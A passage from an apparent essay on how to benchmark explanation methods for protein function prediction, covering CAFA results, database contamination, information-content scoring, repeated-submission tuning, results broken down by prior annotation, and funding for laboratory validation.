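CAFA3 commissioned screens like this, including the one on *Candida*, and prediction methods did poorly on them. For biofilms, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.60 in either *Candida* or the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In *Pseudomonas*, a simple baseline beat every method. It looked for genes whose expression rises and falls with that of known biofilm genes. Explaining a sequence model there would have meant explaining predictions worse than the baseline's.

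A smaller experiment on fruit flies went better. The researchers used earlier CAFA predictions to choose 29 genes, reduced the activity of each in a part of the brain associated with memory, and found that 12 affected long-term memory (11 according to the paper's introduction). The hit rate was 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%. Calculating the enrichment would also require the hit rate of randomly chosen fly genes in the same test.

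### Contamination by public databases

A benchmark is contaminated when its answers have already reached the model or the people who built it. This can happen even when predictions are due before the answers appear in the main database. CAFA3's organisers noticed an unusual number of new *Candida* annotations, learned that a specialised database had held them for years before they moved to the main one, and removed them from the test.

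Published knowledge can also enter through the explanations, because language models often write them. Hu and colleagues used ESMC features, 2,984 of which GPT-5 classed as ligand-binding sites, where a protein holds another molecule. GPT-5 may have based some of these descriptions on papers about the proteins, so a correct description doesn't prove that the feature revealed anything. The organisers could give the same language model the same proteins without the feature's activity. If the model proposes the same function, they shouldn't credit the feature.

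Removing familiar proteins from the test also helps, but it leaves less data. Jedryszek and Crook repeated their checks without the proteins that the language model had seen when it wrote the descriptions, and none of their conclusions changed. When they excluded proteins more broadly, two features could no longer be tested and another fell below the threshold for success.

Schwartz and colleagues recommend dated copies of all databases. When a company doesn't release its model, they also want certificates of what was in the training data, logs of the evaluation and audits for leaks. A benchmark built on experiments that nobody has yet performed needs fewer of these safeguards, since the results can't be in any training data. But it still needs BLASTp as a baseline, in case the answer can be inferred from a closely related protein.

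### Credit for new findings

Easy findings can dominate a count of successes. CAFA3 removed proteins whose only new annotation was "protein binding", because this says little about what a protein does. It also used a measure that gives more weight to specific functions. The information content of a function is

information = −log₂(probability of the function, given its more general parent functions)

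so a function that half of the eligible proteins have is worth 1 bit, and one that a thousandth of them have is worth about 10. The measure, called S_min, is the lowest value, over all score thresholds, of

√(missed² + wrong²)

where "missed" is the average information in the true functions that a method left out, and "wrong" is the average information in the false ones it proposed. The best method for molecular function had a smaller lead on this measure than on the ordinary F1.

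A rare function can still be obvious for a particular protein. To reward novelty, a benchmark of explanations could give extra credit for confirmed findings that were absent from the frozen databases and that the baseline methods did not propose within the same budget. Surprising findings that have not been confirmed should get no credit, because random guesses are also surprising.

This conflicts with one common use of explanations. Schwartz and colleagues say interpretability can help people judge a model's reliability by its consistency with prior knowledge. That may be sensible for someone choosing software, but a benchmark shouldn't score this consistency because, as discussed earlier, doing so penalizes new findings.

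### Tuning to the score

Repeated submissions let teams improve their score without improving their method. Suppose a team enters 100 versions of an explanation method, all with a true hit rate of 10%, and each version has 430 independent tests. Chance alone would give the best version a measured hit rate of about 13.6%. A team that published only that version would appear to have raised the hit rate by more than a third.

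Schwartz and colleagues suggest limiting how often teams can submit, rounding the published scores, and keeping both a public dataset for practice and a secret one that the organisers use only occasionally and replace regularly. With laboratory tests, the cost of each submission already limits how many a team can make, though a rich company could afford more than a university group. Allowing every team one final list per round would be fairer.

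### Why a single score misleads

A benchmark's single overall score can hide which problems a method solves. The LAFA benchmark applies CAFA's approach continuously instead of every few years. PROTEA's developers report that their set of function-prediction models came first on 7,401 proteins from September 2025 to March 2026.

| Method | No knowledge | Limited knowledge | Partial knowledge | Overall |
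|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEA | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| TransFew, the previous leader | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.230 | 0.381 |
| PROTEA, similarity search only | 0.412 | 0.394 | 0.165 | 0.324 |

"No knowledge" means the protein had no previous experimental annotations. "Limited knowledge" means it had some, but only about other aspects of its function, and "partial knowledge" means it already had some about the aspect being predicted. PROTEA leads overall because it does much better on proteins with no annotations, but it is slightly behind TransFew, which ranks second overall, in the other two groups. TransFew is probably the better choice for a curator who wants to complete existing records.

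*Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* describes a separate evaluation for partly annotated proteins, which CAFA's organisers introduced in the fifth round. A benchmark for explanations should divide its results at least as finely, with separate hit rates for familiar and unfamiliar proteins, for correct and incorrect model predictions, and for each type of claim. It should also report the cost per finding separately, because laboratories pay very different prices for a test.

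### Who pays for the experiments

Delayed scoring is cheap because other people's grants have paid for the experiments. It still needs staff to collect the annotations and remove the old ones, and prizes don't meet that need. In *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, Friedberg (2025) announced $50,000 in prize money for CAFA's sixth round, which would buy 25 tests at $2,000 each.

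Schwartz and colleagues want funders to support benchmarks for several years at a time and a neutral body, such as a professional society, to run them. They also want the requirements to be light enough for small laboratories to meet. They point to Target 2035, a project that plans to measure how small molecules bind across a wide range of human proteins and to publish the negative results too. It has already helped launch a prediction challenge through two existing competition platforms, DREAM and CACHE.

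Companies that sell interpretability tools have an obvious reason to contribute, but they shouldn't choose what the candidates are compared against, run the assay or decide whether to publish the results. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent laboratory could do the tests.

The cheapest good option is probably to use experiments that are already planned. In CASP, the long-running challenge in protein structure prediction, laboratories agree to keep newly solved structures secret until teams have submitted their predictions. Similarly, a group about to screen every gene in a bacterium could hold back its results for three months while biologists with and without explanations submit their lists of candidates. The screen would cost no extra money, and it would cover every candidate on both lists.
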